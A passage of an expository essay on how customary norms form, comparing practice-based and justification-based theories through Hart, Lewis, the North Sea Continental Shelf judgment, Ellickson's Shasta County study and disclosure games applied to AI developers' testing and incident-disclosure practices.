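# How customary norms form: observed practice or normative justification

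## What a customary rule is and when it binds

A customary norm is a rule that nobody enacted but that a group treats as a standard for judging conduct. Queues, trades, professions and much of the law between states depend on such norms. No text fixes what they require or when they began, a difficulty that written rules mostly avoid. Suppose that most companies in an industry voluntarily run a safety check that no statute requires, and then one of them stops. Has it broken a rule, or has it only changed a policy it was free to change?

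Theorists give three main answers. Practice-based theorists say that a customary norm exists because of what people do, expect and enforce, so they would look at how the industry behaves and how it reacts to the company that stopped. Justification-based theorists say that common practice obliges the company only if there is good reason to hold it to that practice. Others combine the two views and say that both practice and justification help determine whether the norm exists and what it requires.

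### Habit, convention, norm and law

Practice, or *usus* in legal Latin, is what the members of a group regularly do, as an observer could record it. But quite different things can produce the same record.

If most people in an office drink coffee at eleven, they share a habit. Each would go on drinking coffee if the others gave it up, and a colleague who switches to water wrongs nobody. A group of friends who all use one messaging app follow a convention, a regularity that each person prefers to follow because the others do. Each would switch apps if the rest did, and anyone who switches alone mostly harms herself. Queueing at a bus stop is a customary norm. Someone who walks to the front gains by it, and the people behind object, including some who would have caught the bus anyway. They think the objection is deserved, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used this critical reaction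 to tell a rule from a habit. A speed limit is enacted law. An authority adopted it, in words, on a known date, and it stays in force even on a road where nearly everyone drives faster, whereas a queueing norm would cease to exist if nearly everyone ignored it.

The same conduct can belong to several of these categories (driving on the right is both a convention and a statutory duty), and a habit can become a norm over time. In the industry with the safety check, an observer who sees from a log that nine in ten companies run the check cannot tell from the log alone why they do. Each may find the check cheap, may run it because buyers compare results and want them in the same format, or may think that a company which skips it deserves blame. A company that stops running the check breaks a customary norm only in the last case.

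Which norms a group has is a descriptive question, separate from the normative question of which norms others should hold it to. The answers can differ. The officers of a police unit may have a settled norm against reporting one another's misconduct and may shun anyone who breaks it, but a sociologist who records that norm is not endorsing it. Likewise, an excellent rule that hardly anyone follows is not a custom. Much of the disagreement between the practice-based and justification-based accounts is over whether anyone can finish the descriptive task without starting on the normative one. Observation is enough if "this group has a norm" means only that its members conform and criticise those who don't, but not if it means that the members really are under an obligation.

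### Practice plus *opinio juris*

The best-known legal test for custom comes from international law, which has no legislature above the states and relies heavily on unwritten rules. Article 38(1)(b) of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, the founding text of the United Nations court that decides disputes between states, directs the judges to apply "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law". The wording seems reversed, since one would expect the practice to be evidence of the custom. Even so, lawyers universally treat it as an authentic definition, according to Haggenmacher (2021), in *An archaeological look at ‘international custom as evidence of a general practice accepted as law’*. They find two elements in it, a general practice and *opinio juris*, which is the acceptance of that practice as legally required or permitted, as opposed to convenient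 or polite.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that works to codify and develop international law, studied how judges and officials should apply the test. Its history of the project, *Identification of customary international law*, runs from Michael Wood's appointment as special rapporteur in 2012 to the adoption of sixteen conclusions in 2018. The conclusions are guidance, not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them that December, and their text is in the annex to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019). Under these conclusions, a practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not have lasted any particular time. States must also follow it with a sense of legal right or obligation, and anyone who applies the test must establish this separately from the practice.

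The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) explains why the two inquiries are kept apart. A practice that is not accepted as law is only a usage, however uniform it is. States roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, for example, but nobody thinks the law requires it. A belief that something is law is only an aspiration if no practice accompanies it. Nor does a state show acceptance of a custom by complying with domestic law or by obeying a treaty because it is a treaty. The Commission also considers whether other states accept the practice as law, and a state's silence can count as acceptance if it knew of the practice and had time and reason to respond.

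The commentary adds that conduct that burdens a state, or goes against its clear interests, is better evidence that the state feels obliged than conduct that suits it. It also notes that departures from a practice do not automatically undermine the rule. A state supports the rule when it denies the breach or claims an exception that the rule itself contains. By the same reasoning, a company that stops its safety check but insists it ran an equivalent one under another name gives better evidence of a norm than a company that sees nothing to explain.

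Some theorists, including the legal philosopher Gerald Postema, reject this way of dividing custom, but the Commission reports that neither states nor courts have adopted a theory that drops one of the elements.

### The North Sea Continental Shelf judgment

The standard illustration of the test is a case that the International Court of Justice (1969) decided between West Germany and two of its neighbours, Denmark and the Netherlands. They disagreed over how to divide the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from a coast. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to draw the boundaries by equidistance, which gives each country every point nearer to its own coast than to its neighbour's. Because the German coast curves inward between the other two, the equidistance lines bend towards each other and soon meet. West Germany would have received only a rough triangle of seabed, with nothing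 beyond its tip.

Denmark and the Netherlands relied on Article 6 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf. It required adjacent states to settle their boundary by agreement and, failing that, to use equidistance unless special circumstances justified another line. West Germany was not a party to the treaty, so its neighbours had to show that the rule was also custom and applied whether or not a state had joined the treaty. They lost by 11 votes to 6, according to the case summary *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*.

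The Court began with the rule as it stood in 1958. The treaty's drafters had considered several methods and settled on equidistance only after a committee of hydrographers recommended it in 1953. The committee had been asked about territorial waters, and it warned that the method would sometimes give an inequitable result. The judges did not think a rule its own drafters had proposed so hesitantly was an emerging custom. The treaty also let any state opt out of Article 6 by reservation, but a customary rule must apply equally to every state.

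The judges accepted that a treaty can give rise to a custom afterwards, even quickly. They required practice that was "extensive and virtually uniform", included the states whose interests were specially affected, and showed a general recognition of legal obligation. Article 6 was poorly suited to becoming custom because it put equidistance second to agreement and qualified it with "special circumstances" whose meaning was still in dispute. The treaty had been in force for less than five years, and the Court thought the number of states that had joined was respectable but hardly sufficient.

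There remained the boundaries themselves. Denmark and the Netherlands could point to about fifteen cases in which states had used equidistance or planned to. The Court discounted them on several grounds:

- More than half of the states concerned were parties to the treaty or soon became so. Presumably they were applying the treaty, and their conduct showed nothing about custom.
- The other states might have had any number of reasons, convenience for the mapmaker among them. The judges saw "not a shred of evidence" that these states believed a mandatory customary rule applied.
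- Nearly all the cases concerned countries facing each other across water, where a median line splits the area evenly. West Germany and its neighbours lie side by side, and there the method can distort.

Examples from lakes, rivers and territorial waters did not help either, because the distortion is slight close to shore and grows farther out. A line that is 5 kilometres off course 5 kilometres from the coast will be more than 30 kilometres off beyond 100 kilometres.

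The judges added that even many more instances would not have been enough, because frequency does not prove a sense of duty. States almost always perform certain ceremonial acts, for example, but only out of courtesy. The judges took this reasoning from the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Court's predecessor held that states do not show that they feel obliged to refrain from prosecuting just by refraining.

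The case is weaker evidence that practice alone cannot make a rule than this passage suggests, because the practice was thin as well. The Court itself doubted that fifteen boundaries were more than a very small share of those the world might need, and its remark about a larger number of instances concerned a situation that was not before it. Judge Manfred Lachs dissented. According to a students' digest, Casebriefs' *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, he counted the states that had followed equidistance in agreements or legislation, or had acquiesced when others did, and found the practice widespread enough for a general rule. The digest links his position to scholars who would presume *opinio juris* from uniform conduct in matters that normally involve legal rights. If that presumption is sound, the two elements are much less separate, and the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove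 what.

Part of the judgment has little to do with counting. The Court's "essential reason" for refusing to make equidistance compulsory was that applying it everywhere would conflict with principles that had governed the subject from the start. Those principles require states to settle such boundaries by agreement, and the agreement must be equitable. The Court traced them to a United States proclamation of 1945, later proclamations by other states and the drafters' deliberations, without scrutinizing them as it did the fifteen boundaries. The judges insisted that a rule of law itself called for equity and that they were not applying justice in the abstract. Still, a reader inclined to the justification-based account can fairly point out that the rule that failed was the one with the unfair result. States kept using equidistance anyway. Sovereign Limits' *The North Sea Continental Shelf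 Cases* describes the method as still widely used, as one would expect of a convenient but optional practice.

### Companies are not states

None of this applies directly to an industry. Under the fourth of the 2018 conclusions, only the conduct of states and international organisations can create customary international law, and the International Law Commission names transnational corporations among the excluded actors. Even if every company in the world ran the same safety check out of a sense of legal duty, that would not create a rule of customary international law. The sixteenth conclusion recognises customs among a limited number of participants, but those participants must also be states. Company conduct can matter indirectly, when it prompts states to act or when states endorse it or react to it.

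We can ask the same two questions of any group: whether a practice is general and, separately, whether members follow it because they think they must. For companies, the second question needs rewording, because a firm may believe that every responsible firm owes its customers a certain check without believing that the law requires it. The nearest counterpart to *opinio juris* is therefore acceptance of the practice as a standard for judging firms. Companies are also subject to legislatures and courts, which can confirm, change or override an industry's custom in a way that nobody can for states.

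Two practices of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, raise the question today. Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous capabilities and failures before releasing it. Testers might, for instance, check whether the model gives real help to someone breaking into computer networks. A developer may also publish a safety framework, a document stating which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk.

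Incident disclosure means telling the authorities, those affected or the public that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Disclosure often damages the developer's reputation. This makes voluntary disclosure stronger evidence that the developer felt obliged to disclose, by the Commission's reasoning about conduct that goes against the actor's own interests.

### Four senses of "binding"

"Binding" has four senses in this setting, and whether a developer that gives up either practice has broken a binding rule depends on which sense is meant.

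A rule may be binding in the sense that people criticize those who break it. When a developer breaks such a rule, rivals, customers, employees or outside researchers blame the developer and think the blame is deserved. The developer may lose staff or business as a result, but it faces no legal claim for breaking the rule.

A customary rule may bind a developer through the standard of care, the level of caution that negligence law expects of a reasonable person or firm. If someone injured by a model sues its developer, the court may consider what other developers do when it decides how much caution was reasonable. The developer could then owe damages for omitting a test that no statute mentions.

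A contract with a customer or a government agency can bind a developer to test. Usually only the other party can enforce this duty, and it ends when the contract does.

Finally, a statute can require the test or the disclosure, and a regulator or prosecutor can enforce it against every company it covers, including those that never followed the practice. Customary international law similarly binds states that signed no treaty, although a state that objected openly and persistently while the rule was forming can be exempt.

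A rule can easily bind in one of these senses and not in another. A developer may be fiercely criticized for something that carries no liability, or may neglect a statutory duty without anyone in the industry resenting it. A statute also doesn't prove that a custom came before it. Codification, the writing of an existing practice into a statute, treaty or official code, does presuppose a custom, but legislators also act because companies are not doing what the legislators want. The International Law Commission likewise warns that when the same provision appears in many treaties, the states may have included it precisely because no customary rule existed.

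## The view that practice makes the rule

Practice-based theorists think that a customary norm needs only conduct, expectations and enforcement, without anything like the vote by which a legislature passes a statute. This view appeals largely because an observer can check all three elements. It may also explain how people who never agreed to anything can end up with rules, a puzzle that David Hume took up in the eighteenth century.

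### Convention without agreement

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Hume held that promising and government arise separately, both from convention. He thought Thomas Hobbes was wrong to trace government to a contract, because contracting is a kind of promising, and promising works only among people who already share the convention that certain words commit the speaker. By convention, Hume meant a sense of common interest that leads each person to do his part because he sees the others doing theirs. For example, two men in a rowing boat pull in time without having promised each other anything. Hume thought property begins in the same way, when each person leaves his neighbours' goods alone because he expects them to leave his alone.

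The American philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into a definition in his book *Convention* (1969). He used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two friends want to have dinner together and either of two restaurants would do. Each will go wherever she expects the other to go. Lewis called this a coordination problem, and he took a convention to be a lasting solution to one that recurs. A regularity R in a group's behaviour is a convention if the following hold whenever the situation comes up:

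- Everyone conforms to R.
- Everyone expects everyone else to conform to R.
- Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
- Everyone prefers that everyone conform to R, provided that at least all but one do.
- There is an alternative, R′, that nobody could follow at the same time as R, and everyone would prefer general conformity to R′ if at least all but one conformed to that instead.

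These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Driving on the right meets these conditions, with driving on the left as R′. The fourth condition explains why a convention sustains itself, and the fifth shows in what sense it is arbitrary. Lewis also allowed for occasional exceptions.

Some philosophers think David Lewis made the participants in a convention too reflective. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is surely still conventional. James Bernard Murphy, in *Habit and Convention at the Foundation of Custom* (2020), argues that custom is rooted in habit as well as convention, and he finds both roots in Aristotle's two words for custom, *ethos* and *nomos*. If he is right, people may keep following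 a custom for some time after it has stopped serving them.

A more serious complaint is that Lewis's conditions don't mention what anyone ought to do. Lewis anticipated this and argued that once a convention prevails, each member can see that the others expect and want her to conform, and conforming also suits her own preferences. He assumed that a person normally ought to do what suits both herself and the people around her. So she ought to conform, and people who see her fail to will tend to reproach or distrust her. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since rational people could share a convention in Lewis's sense without ever regarding it as a norm or enforcing it.

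In *Norms in Law and Economics*, McAdams and Rasmusen (2005) call a regularity a norm only if people's beliefs about right and wrong help to support it, as Gilbert would. They suggest checking first whether self-interest would explain the behaviour. But they also think that conventions quickly turn into norms. Once everyone expects motorists to keep right, people regard a driver on the left as immoral and not merely foolish. Gilbert's point therefore weakens the practice-based account only to a limited extent, though the account has to include something besides matching behaviour and interests.

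### Hart's signs of a rule

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart described in detail the critical reaction that separates a rule from a habit. One of his examples was the custom that men bare their heads when they enter church.

If a man keeps his hat on in church, others criticise him and press him to take it off. They treat the lapse itself as a good reason for the criticism, and usually he does too. At least some members of the congregation use the pattern as a standard for everyone, themselves included, and they express it in words like "ought" and "wrong". People don't use these words when a colleague breaks a mere habit, such as drinking coffee every morning. Hart called this use of a standard the internal aspect of rules. He denied that it was a matter of feeling, since a man can apply the rule to himself and others without feeling compelled.

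Perry (2012), in *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*, describes a social rule in Hart's theory as a social practice with an external, behavioural side and an internal, attitudinal one. Both sides are facts about the group. An anthropologist who thinks hats in church are harmless can still report accurately that the group's members take theirs off and believe they should. Hart's theory is therefore practice-based, even though attitudes play a large part in it.

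Under this theory, evidence of a norm is harder to gather when everyone complies. If every company in an industry has run the same safety check for ten years, nobody has had occasion to criticise a lapse or to answer such criticism, so two of Hart's signs remain untested. A single well-documented lapse may reveal more about the norm than those ten years of compliance.

### Two disclosure games

People often lose something by conforming, or by criticising those who don't, so practice-based theorists also have to explain why people keep doing either. Suppose two companies build similar AI systems and each must decide whether to disclose its incidents or conceal them. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better for the company concerned.

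| What the companies do | Coordination version | Dilemma version |
|---|---|---|
| Both disclose | 4 each | 3 each |
| Both conceal | 3 each | 1 each |
| One discloses, the other conceals | Discloser 0, concealer 3 | Discloser 0, concealer 5 |

In the coordination version, a company gains from disclosing only if the other company discloses too. Perhaps pooled reports let them fix a fault they share, while a company that reports alone merely looks worse than its rival. If a company thinks the other will disclose with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from disclosing and 3 from concealing, whatever the other does, so it will disclose only if *p* is above 0.75.

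Once both companies disclose, neither gains by concealing, so the practice can continue without punishment. But it depends on each company's confidence that the other will disclose. A rumour that lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the value of disclosing from 3.2 to 2.8, below the 3 from concealing, and both companies may stop although neither wanted to. Larger groups are more fragile if the benefit depends on everyone taking part. A company that expects each of its ten rivals to disclose with an independent probability of 0.97 should put the chance that all ten will do so at only about 0.74. Disclosure is much easier to sustain when concealing is less attractive. If concealing were worth 2 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 0.5.

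This version has the structure of the stag hunt, a game named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if all of them try but can each catch a hare alone. The philosopher Seumas Miller used this game against Lewis. A hare hunter does not care whether the others hunt hares too, so hare hunting fails Lewis's fourth condition and cannot serve as the required alternative to stag hunting. Concealment fails here for the same reason, because it yields 3 whatever the rival does. Mutual disclosure would therefore not be a convention on Lewis's strict definition. Miller concluded from such cases that a convention needs no conventional alternative. The looser definition, a regularity that each follows because the others do, avoids the problem.

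In the dilemma version, a company earns more by concealing than by disclosing, whatever the rival does (5 against 3 if the rival discloses, 1 against 0 if it doesn't). If the companies meet only once, both conceal and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had disclosed.

Repetition can make disclosure the better choice. Suppose each company discloses until the other conceals, and then conceals in every later period. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. A company that always discloses gets 3 in every period, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A company that conceals gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Disclosure is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ is at least 0.5. Concealing gains a company 2 once and loses it 2 in every later period, so a company that values future payoffs enough will disclose.

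The threat deters concealment only if the rival can find out about it. If the rival learns of a concealed incident only with probability *q*, and cannot infer it from its own results, then δ must be at least 1/(1 + *q*). That is about 0.67 when the chance of discovery is one in two, and about 0.91 when it is one in ten. The arrangement also fails if both companies know which period will be the last, because neither has a reason to disclose in that period, so neither has a reason to disclose in the one before, and so on back to the first. And because the threat is of permanent concealment, one late report that a rival mistakes for concealment ends disclosure for good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Sugden, an economist who wrote on convention after Lewis, argued that a milder strategy could become established in such games. This strategy is tit-for-tat, in which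 each player cooperates for as long as the other does. His example was two academics who swap houses every summer and must each decide whether to leave the other's in good order.

A researcher who found both companies disclosing could not tell from that alone whether they were in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma, though the remedies differ. In a coordination game, the companies need reassurance about each other's intentions. In a prisoner's dilemma, each already knows what the other is tempted to do, and they need monitoring and the prospect of dealing with each other for a long time.

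Criticism, one of Hart's signs, matters here too. Suppose that staff and customers blame a company that conceals while its rival discloses, and that this lowers the company's payoff from 5 to 2. It would now do better to disclose, since it would get 3. The criticism has turned the dilemma into a coordination game, a change that is central to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's theory of norms.

### Cattle trespass in Shasta County

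Ranchers in northern California play something close to the repeated game, and their practice can be compared with a formal law. Most of Shasta County is "open range", where the law does not make a cattle owner pay for damage when his animals stray by accident onto unfenced land. The county's governing board can also "close" an area, and an owner there must pay for the damage even if he was careful. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) investigated whether switching from one rule to the other made any difference. He did most of his interviews in 1982 and gave the residents pseudonyms.

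The switch made very little difference to how neighbours settled their disputes. Nearly all residents held that an owner is responsible for his animals, on both open and closed range. When a neighbour telephones about a stray, a well-regarded rancher fetches it promptly, apologises and thanks the caller. The victims put up with small losses and keep a rough mental account of who owes whom, which also covers water supply, fence repairs and staffing the volunteer fire department. Larry Brennan lost six or seven tons of hay, which he valued at $300 to $500, to the cattle of the rancher Frank Ellis. Ellis offered him hay in return. Brennan declined, partly because he blamed himself for stacking his hay in an unfenced spot and partly because he preferred having Ellis in his debt.

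People first gossip about persistent offenders. After that, a victim may drive the animals somewhere inconvenient for their owner, or threaten to kill them. Six landowners told Ellickson that they had made such threats, although killing trespassing livestock is a crime, and he learned of two people who had shot cattle. Suing itself breaches the norm. In most years nobody sues over damage by stray livestock, and an adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall any rancher's claim for trespass damage in twenty years. When a cattleman just south of the county agreed to pay damages, others rebuked him for setting a precedent.

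All of Hart's signs are present, since neighbours criticise, offenders apologise, and residents speak of what "isn't right". The law can hardly be the source of the norm, because on open range the norm demands more than the law does. Mistakes about which law applied don't explain the norm either. Of the 25 residents Ellickson asked, 21 correctly said which kind of range they lived in, though he warned that a recent political fight had probably made them unusually well informed.

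That fight was about Ellis, who had been in the county for a decade and seemed not to care what anyone thought of him. Residents complained to the county cattlemen's association, hoping he would care about his standing with other large ranchers, but he did not. The repeated-game model predicts trouble with a player who gives little weight to future relations. The residents then turned to the law. A county supervisor told Ellis that he would support closing the range unless Ellis built three miles of fence. Ellickson also found that the threat of closure could get cattlemen's attention, mainly because they expected closure to hurt them when a car hit one of their animals. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of his later book on the county, notes that Ellickson himself suggests in places that the law affects informal order.

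So the study is good evidence that a practice can produce a norm without the law's help, but weaker evidence that the norm can restrain someone determined to break it. It also concerns people who live near one another for decades and own large, branded animals, which neighbours can observe much more easily than an incident that a company conceals.

### Custom between states

International lawyers call custom "traditional" when they infer a rule from many particular acts of states rather than mainly from declarations and treaties. Anthony D'Amato gave this approach a rigorous form in *The Concept of Custom in International Law* (1971). He counted what states do or refrain from doing as practice, but not what they merely claim. He distrusted attempts to identify a state's beliefs because a state has no mind. He replaced *opinio juris* with the requirement that, for a custom to begin, someone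 must have publicly articulated the rule before or alongside the act.

The continental shelf is perhaps his best case. Before 1945 coastal states had no general right to seabed resources beyond their territorial waters. On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed that the United States regarded the resources of its shelf as its own, while the waters above remained open to navigation. Other governments copied the claim instead of contesting it. Mexico followed within weeks, Argentina in 1946, and several Gulf states in 1949. Chile and Peru went further in 1947 and claimed the sea itself out to 200 nautical miles, and those claims drew protests.

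As late as 1951, Lord Asquith, arbitrating an oil concession dispute in Abu Dhabi, found that the doctrine of the continental shelf had not yet become law. The Geneva Convention of 1958 recognised the coastal state's exclusive rights over the shelf. In 1969 the International Court of Justice treated those rights as custom but denied that status to equidistance, and it described Truman's proclamation as the starting point of the law on the subject. A unilateral claim that other states imitated had become a general rule in less than 25 years, while the wider claim that they resisted had not become law at that time.

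The customary rules in this history formed largely because states stayed silent. Under the persistent objector rule, a state is exempt from a customary rule only if it objected while the rule was still forming. The International Law Commission's fifteenth conclusion requires the state to express its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it. The Commission leaves aside peremptory norms, such as the prohibition of genocide. Most lawyers think a state cannot exempt itself from these norms by objecting.

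The usual example is a 1951 dispute between Britain and Norway over fishing grounds. Britain argued that custom limited the line a state may draw across the mouth of a bay to ten nautical miles. The International Court of Justice found no such general rule and added that the rule could not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it. The Court did not need this second point to decide the case, so the case is weaker authority for it than its fame suggests.

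The exemption is hard to fit into any simple theory. If general practice makes the rule, one state's dissent shouldn't matter. Consent would explain the exemption, but then custom shouldn't bind new states, which had no chance to object, and lawyers generally hold that it does. One solution is to count open dissent as part of the practice, so that the rule forms with an exception for the objector. Social criticism allows no such exception. A company can usually contract out of a trade usage, the settled practice of a line of business, but it cannot silence its critics by announcing early that it will never disclose an incident.

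Self-interest could also explain the spread of claims to the continental shelf, since every coastal state that copied Truman gained seabed. Goldsmith and Posner (1999) argued in *A Theory of Customary International Law* that such self-interest lies behind most supposed custom. They examined neutrality, diplomatic immunity, maritime jurisdiction and prize (the law on capturing ships and cargo in war). They concluded that most of the purported rules reflected a coincidence of interest, in which each state did what suited it regardless of what the others did. They explained the rest as repeated prisoner's dilemmas between pairs of states, or as coercion, which they compared to a monopolist's predatory pricing. They also doubted that many of the worldwide regularities described in textbooks existed.

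Goldsmith and Posner's argument is useful because it gives anyone who claims to have found a custom a reason to ask whether the participants would have behaved the same way without it. On the continental shelf, though, coincidence of interest explains why a state claims its own seabed, but not why it leaves its neighbour's oil alone. Self-interest and custom can also overlap. In the repeated disclosure game, each company discloses out of self-interest, to keep the other's cooperation, and if the companies also blame anyone who stops, they have a customary norm by Hart's test. A practice-based theorist can accept that people have selfish reasons to follow a norm and still say that the norm exists. Goldsmith and Posner's argument instead casts doubt on the further claim that a sense of legal duty adds something to those reasons.

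### Objections and replies

The most familiar objection comes from Hume himself, who observed that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. For example, the argument "Everyone here discloses incidents, so you ought to" lacks a premise linking the practice to the obligation.

Practice-based theorists can reply that they claim only that a group has a norm, and leave open whether anyone should obey it. This answer is sound, but it gives up the claim that practice by itself creates a real obligation. A bolder reply is to supply the missing premise, as Lewis did when he said that one ought to do what serves both one's own preferences and other people's. His premise works well enough in the coordination game, where a company that expects its rival to disclose wants to disclose too, but it works badly in the dilemma,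 where the company would earn 5 in that period by concealing. To argue that the company ought to disclose in the dilemma, one has to appeal to fairness or to the long-run value of the arrangement, and both are normative justifications.

Ronald Dworkin objected that Hart had misdescribed rules altogether, because a practice can help to justify a rule but does not constitute it. A vegetarian may say that people have a duty not to kill animals for food while knowing that no such practice exists. People who agree that lying is wrong seldom think it wrong because others agree. Even where a practice does matter, people can disagree about what it covers. The members of a congregation may all accept that men should bare their heads and still disagree about whether a baby boy's bonnet must come off. Each side claims to know what the rule requires. If the rule were only the shared practice, both sides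 would be confused, because there would be no duty in cases the practice does not cover.

Joseph Raz criticised the theory even though he, like Hart, was a legal positivist, someone who holds that the existence of law depends on social facts and not on merit. *In Defense of the Practice Theory* (2019) lists several other positivists among the theory's critics. Raz argued that Hart could not distinguish a rule from a reason that many people accept. For example, a climber might set out without checking the weather. Others criticise him, he admits that they are right, and all of them say that climbers ought to check. All of Hart's signs of a rule are present, but the danger of storms can explain them without a rule. Raz also objected that people cite rules as reasons for acting, whereas a report of what others do and think is not by itself a reason for anything.

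In a postscript published in 1994, after his death, Hart conceded that his theory did not fit morality. He kept it for conventional rules, which people accept at least partly because the group generally conforms to them. The objections about lying and about the climber, who should check the weather even if nobody else does, therefore no longer apply. A defender can answer the puzzle about the bonnet by saying that a practice, like a written rule, settles the clear cases and leaves some others open. The defender can also answer Raz's complaint about reasons by saying that the anthropologist who reports a rule and the churchgoer who invokes it are doing different things, and that the theory concerns the report.

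These replies save the theory by narrowing it. The narrower theory doesn't cover a safety check that every company would run anyway because it fears its own product. It also leaves out much of what companies most want to know, such as whether a near miss counts as an incident when the practice so far has covered only actual harm. Perry prefers to abandon the theory for what he calls an acceptance theory.

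The last objection is that if practice makes the rule, those whose practice counts most will make rules that suit them. Truman could claim a vast area of seabed because few governments could contest it, and a small state may lack the diplomats to notice an emerging rule, let alone object to it year after year. Sugden's account of property shows how an unequal custom can sustain itself. Suppose two people want an item worth 2. If they share it, each gets 1. If one fights while the other yields, the fighter takes it all. If both fight, the damage leaves each worse off than yielding would have. "Fight if you already hold the item, otherwise yield" is then a stable strategy for both, however the holder got it.

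In *Customary rules versus designed rules*, Zdybel replies with a model in which people don't know one another's preferences and learn them by trial and error. They find out what others will tolerate by cooperating first, by punishing unexpectedly or by letting an offence go. Because each participant has to go along with the emerging rule, it tends to change in ways that leave everyone at least as well off. Legislation, by contrast, comes as a package that nobody can reject piece by piece, so a vested interest can add a clause that favours it. Zdybel argues that the need for everyone to go along makes custom harder for such interests to capture, but also makes it resist reforms that would help most people and harm a few.

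That is a fair point about custom compared with legislation, but it only partly answers the objection. The improvements start from whatever positions people already hold, and a party that can't risk refusing has no real veto. Practice-based theorists have a stronger argument when they say that an unjust norm is still a norm, and that critics need to be able to call it one in order to attack it. If the two largest companies in an industry disclosed only their harmless incidents, and the others came to treat that as the standard, these theorists would record a customary norm of partial disclosure and would need a separate argument to condemn it.

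## The view that a rule must be justified

Justification-based theorists would have that argument before anyone recorded the norm. If the two largest companies disclose only their harmless incidents and the others follow, these theorists see a common practice, but they think it entitles a company to hide its harmful incidents only if someone can give a good reason why it should. Philosophers and lawyers have developed this view mainly for international law, where a court may have to tell a government that it must obey a rule it never signed.

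### From a regularity to a reason

The argument has four steps:

1. A bare regularity gives nobody a reason to comply with it.
2. A binding rule gives the people it covers a reason to comply, even when they would rather not.
3. So something besides the regularity must supply the reason.
4. Only a justification for holding people to the rule can supply it.

The first step is hard to deny, since a regularity doesn't even show which rule people are following. Brian Lepard gives an example in Bradley's *Custom's Future* (2016), a collection of essays on international custom. If states never arrest one another's ambassadors, they may be following a rule against all such arrests, a rule that permits arrest for a few crimes no ambassador has happened to commit, or a duty merely to give an embassy's status due consideration. States might even be free to arrest ambassadors and refrain only because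 they want good relations. Postema (2012), in *Custom, Normative Practice, and the Law*, goes further, arguing that an observer can find indefinitely many patterns in the same conduct, and that only someone who knows what the conduct means to the participants can identify the right one.

The participants' beliefs might determine which rule they follow, but those beliefs do not obviously give anyone a reason to follow it, since a whole group can wrongly believe it has an obligation. Threats and self-interest do give people reasons, but not the kind that amount to a duty, as when a man hands his wallet to a robber. Tasioulas (2015), in *Customary International Law*, similarly argues that law claims to impose obligations of obedience and that only moral standards can justify this claim.

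A practice-based theorist can accept much of this and still reject the conclusion. In the second step, "binding" means that people really have a reason to comply, whereas Hart claimed only that a group has a norm, so the argument works only against someone who thinks that practice alone creates an obligation. The argument is more troubling for courts, because a judge who orders a state to pay compensation is telling the state what it owes rather than reporting local attitudes. Judges in negligence cases sometimes refuse to accept an industry's habits as proof of reasonable care, as an American court did in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

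### Settled expectations

Practice-based theorists reply more boldly that a practice does give people a reason to comply once others rely on it. If a ferry has crossed at eight every morning for years, people on one shore will have taken jobs on the other. The operator can't fairly stop overnight, even if no contract requires the crossing.

Postema cites two legal definitions of custom that make expectation central. The international lawyer Maurice Mendelson requires a constant and uniform practice in circumstances that create a legitimate expectation of similar conduct in future. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for American business law, recognises a usage of trade when people observe it regularly enough "to justify an expectation" that it will govern the transaction. Both definitions need their normative word ("legitimate" in one, "justify" in the other), because a reliable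 expectation doesn't by itself give anyone grounds for complaint. For example, a woman may reliably time her mornings by the sound of her neighbour's car, but she can't complain when he takes a day off.

Andreas Føllesdal's principle of non-manipulation, in Merkouris, Kammerhofer and Arajärvi's *Customary International Law as a Source of International Law* (2022), offers a way to distinguish the ferry from the neighbour's car. Under this principle, we must not harm others who have formed reasonable expectations about our conduct because we deliberately encouraged them to. The ferry operator published a timetable and sold season tickets, but the neighbour did nothing to make anyone rely on him.

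Føllesdal begins with treaties, which many lawyers say bind states because the states consented to them. This doesn't explain why consent binds, and a further act of consent, such as joining a treaty about treaties, only raises the same question. He thinks the principle helps answer it, because a government that signs a treaty deliberately invites others to rely on it. He suggests that the same principle can help justify customary norms that a state never formally accepted.

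The principle also applies differently to two companies that drop the same safety check if one advertised the check for years to win customers and the other ran it quietly for its own purposes. Only the first encouraged anyone to rely on it. For the same reason, the principle hardly applies to a newcomer that never ran or mentioned the check, whereas a custom is supposed to cover newcomers too.

So the reply from expectations does rest on a moral principle, as the fourth step of the argument requires. But the rule itself has to meet only a very low standard, and the eight o'clock ferry need not be the best service anyone could run. A practice-based theorist who adopts the principle can still investigate what people did, what they encouraged and who relied on it, and needs moral argument mainly to explain why these facts matter. This concedes much less than agreeing to judge each custom on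 its merits.

### Three kinds of justification

Theorists who want to examine the rule itself disagree about what to look for. Tasioulas brings in moral judgment twice. States make the first judgment in their *opinio juris*, which he takes to be the view that a rule is morally justified, either as an existing custom or as one that their practice and endorsement ought to create. Their view counts even if it is mistaken. Whoever identifies the custom, often a judge, makes the second by weighing how well the proposed rule fits what states do and say against the moral case for it.

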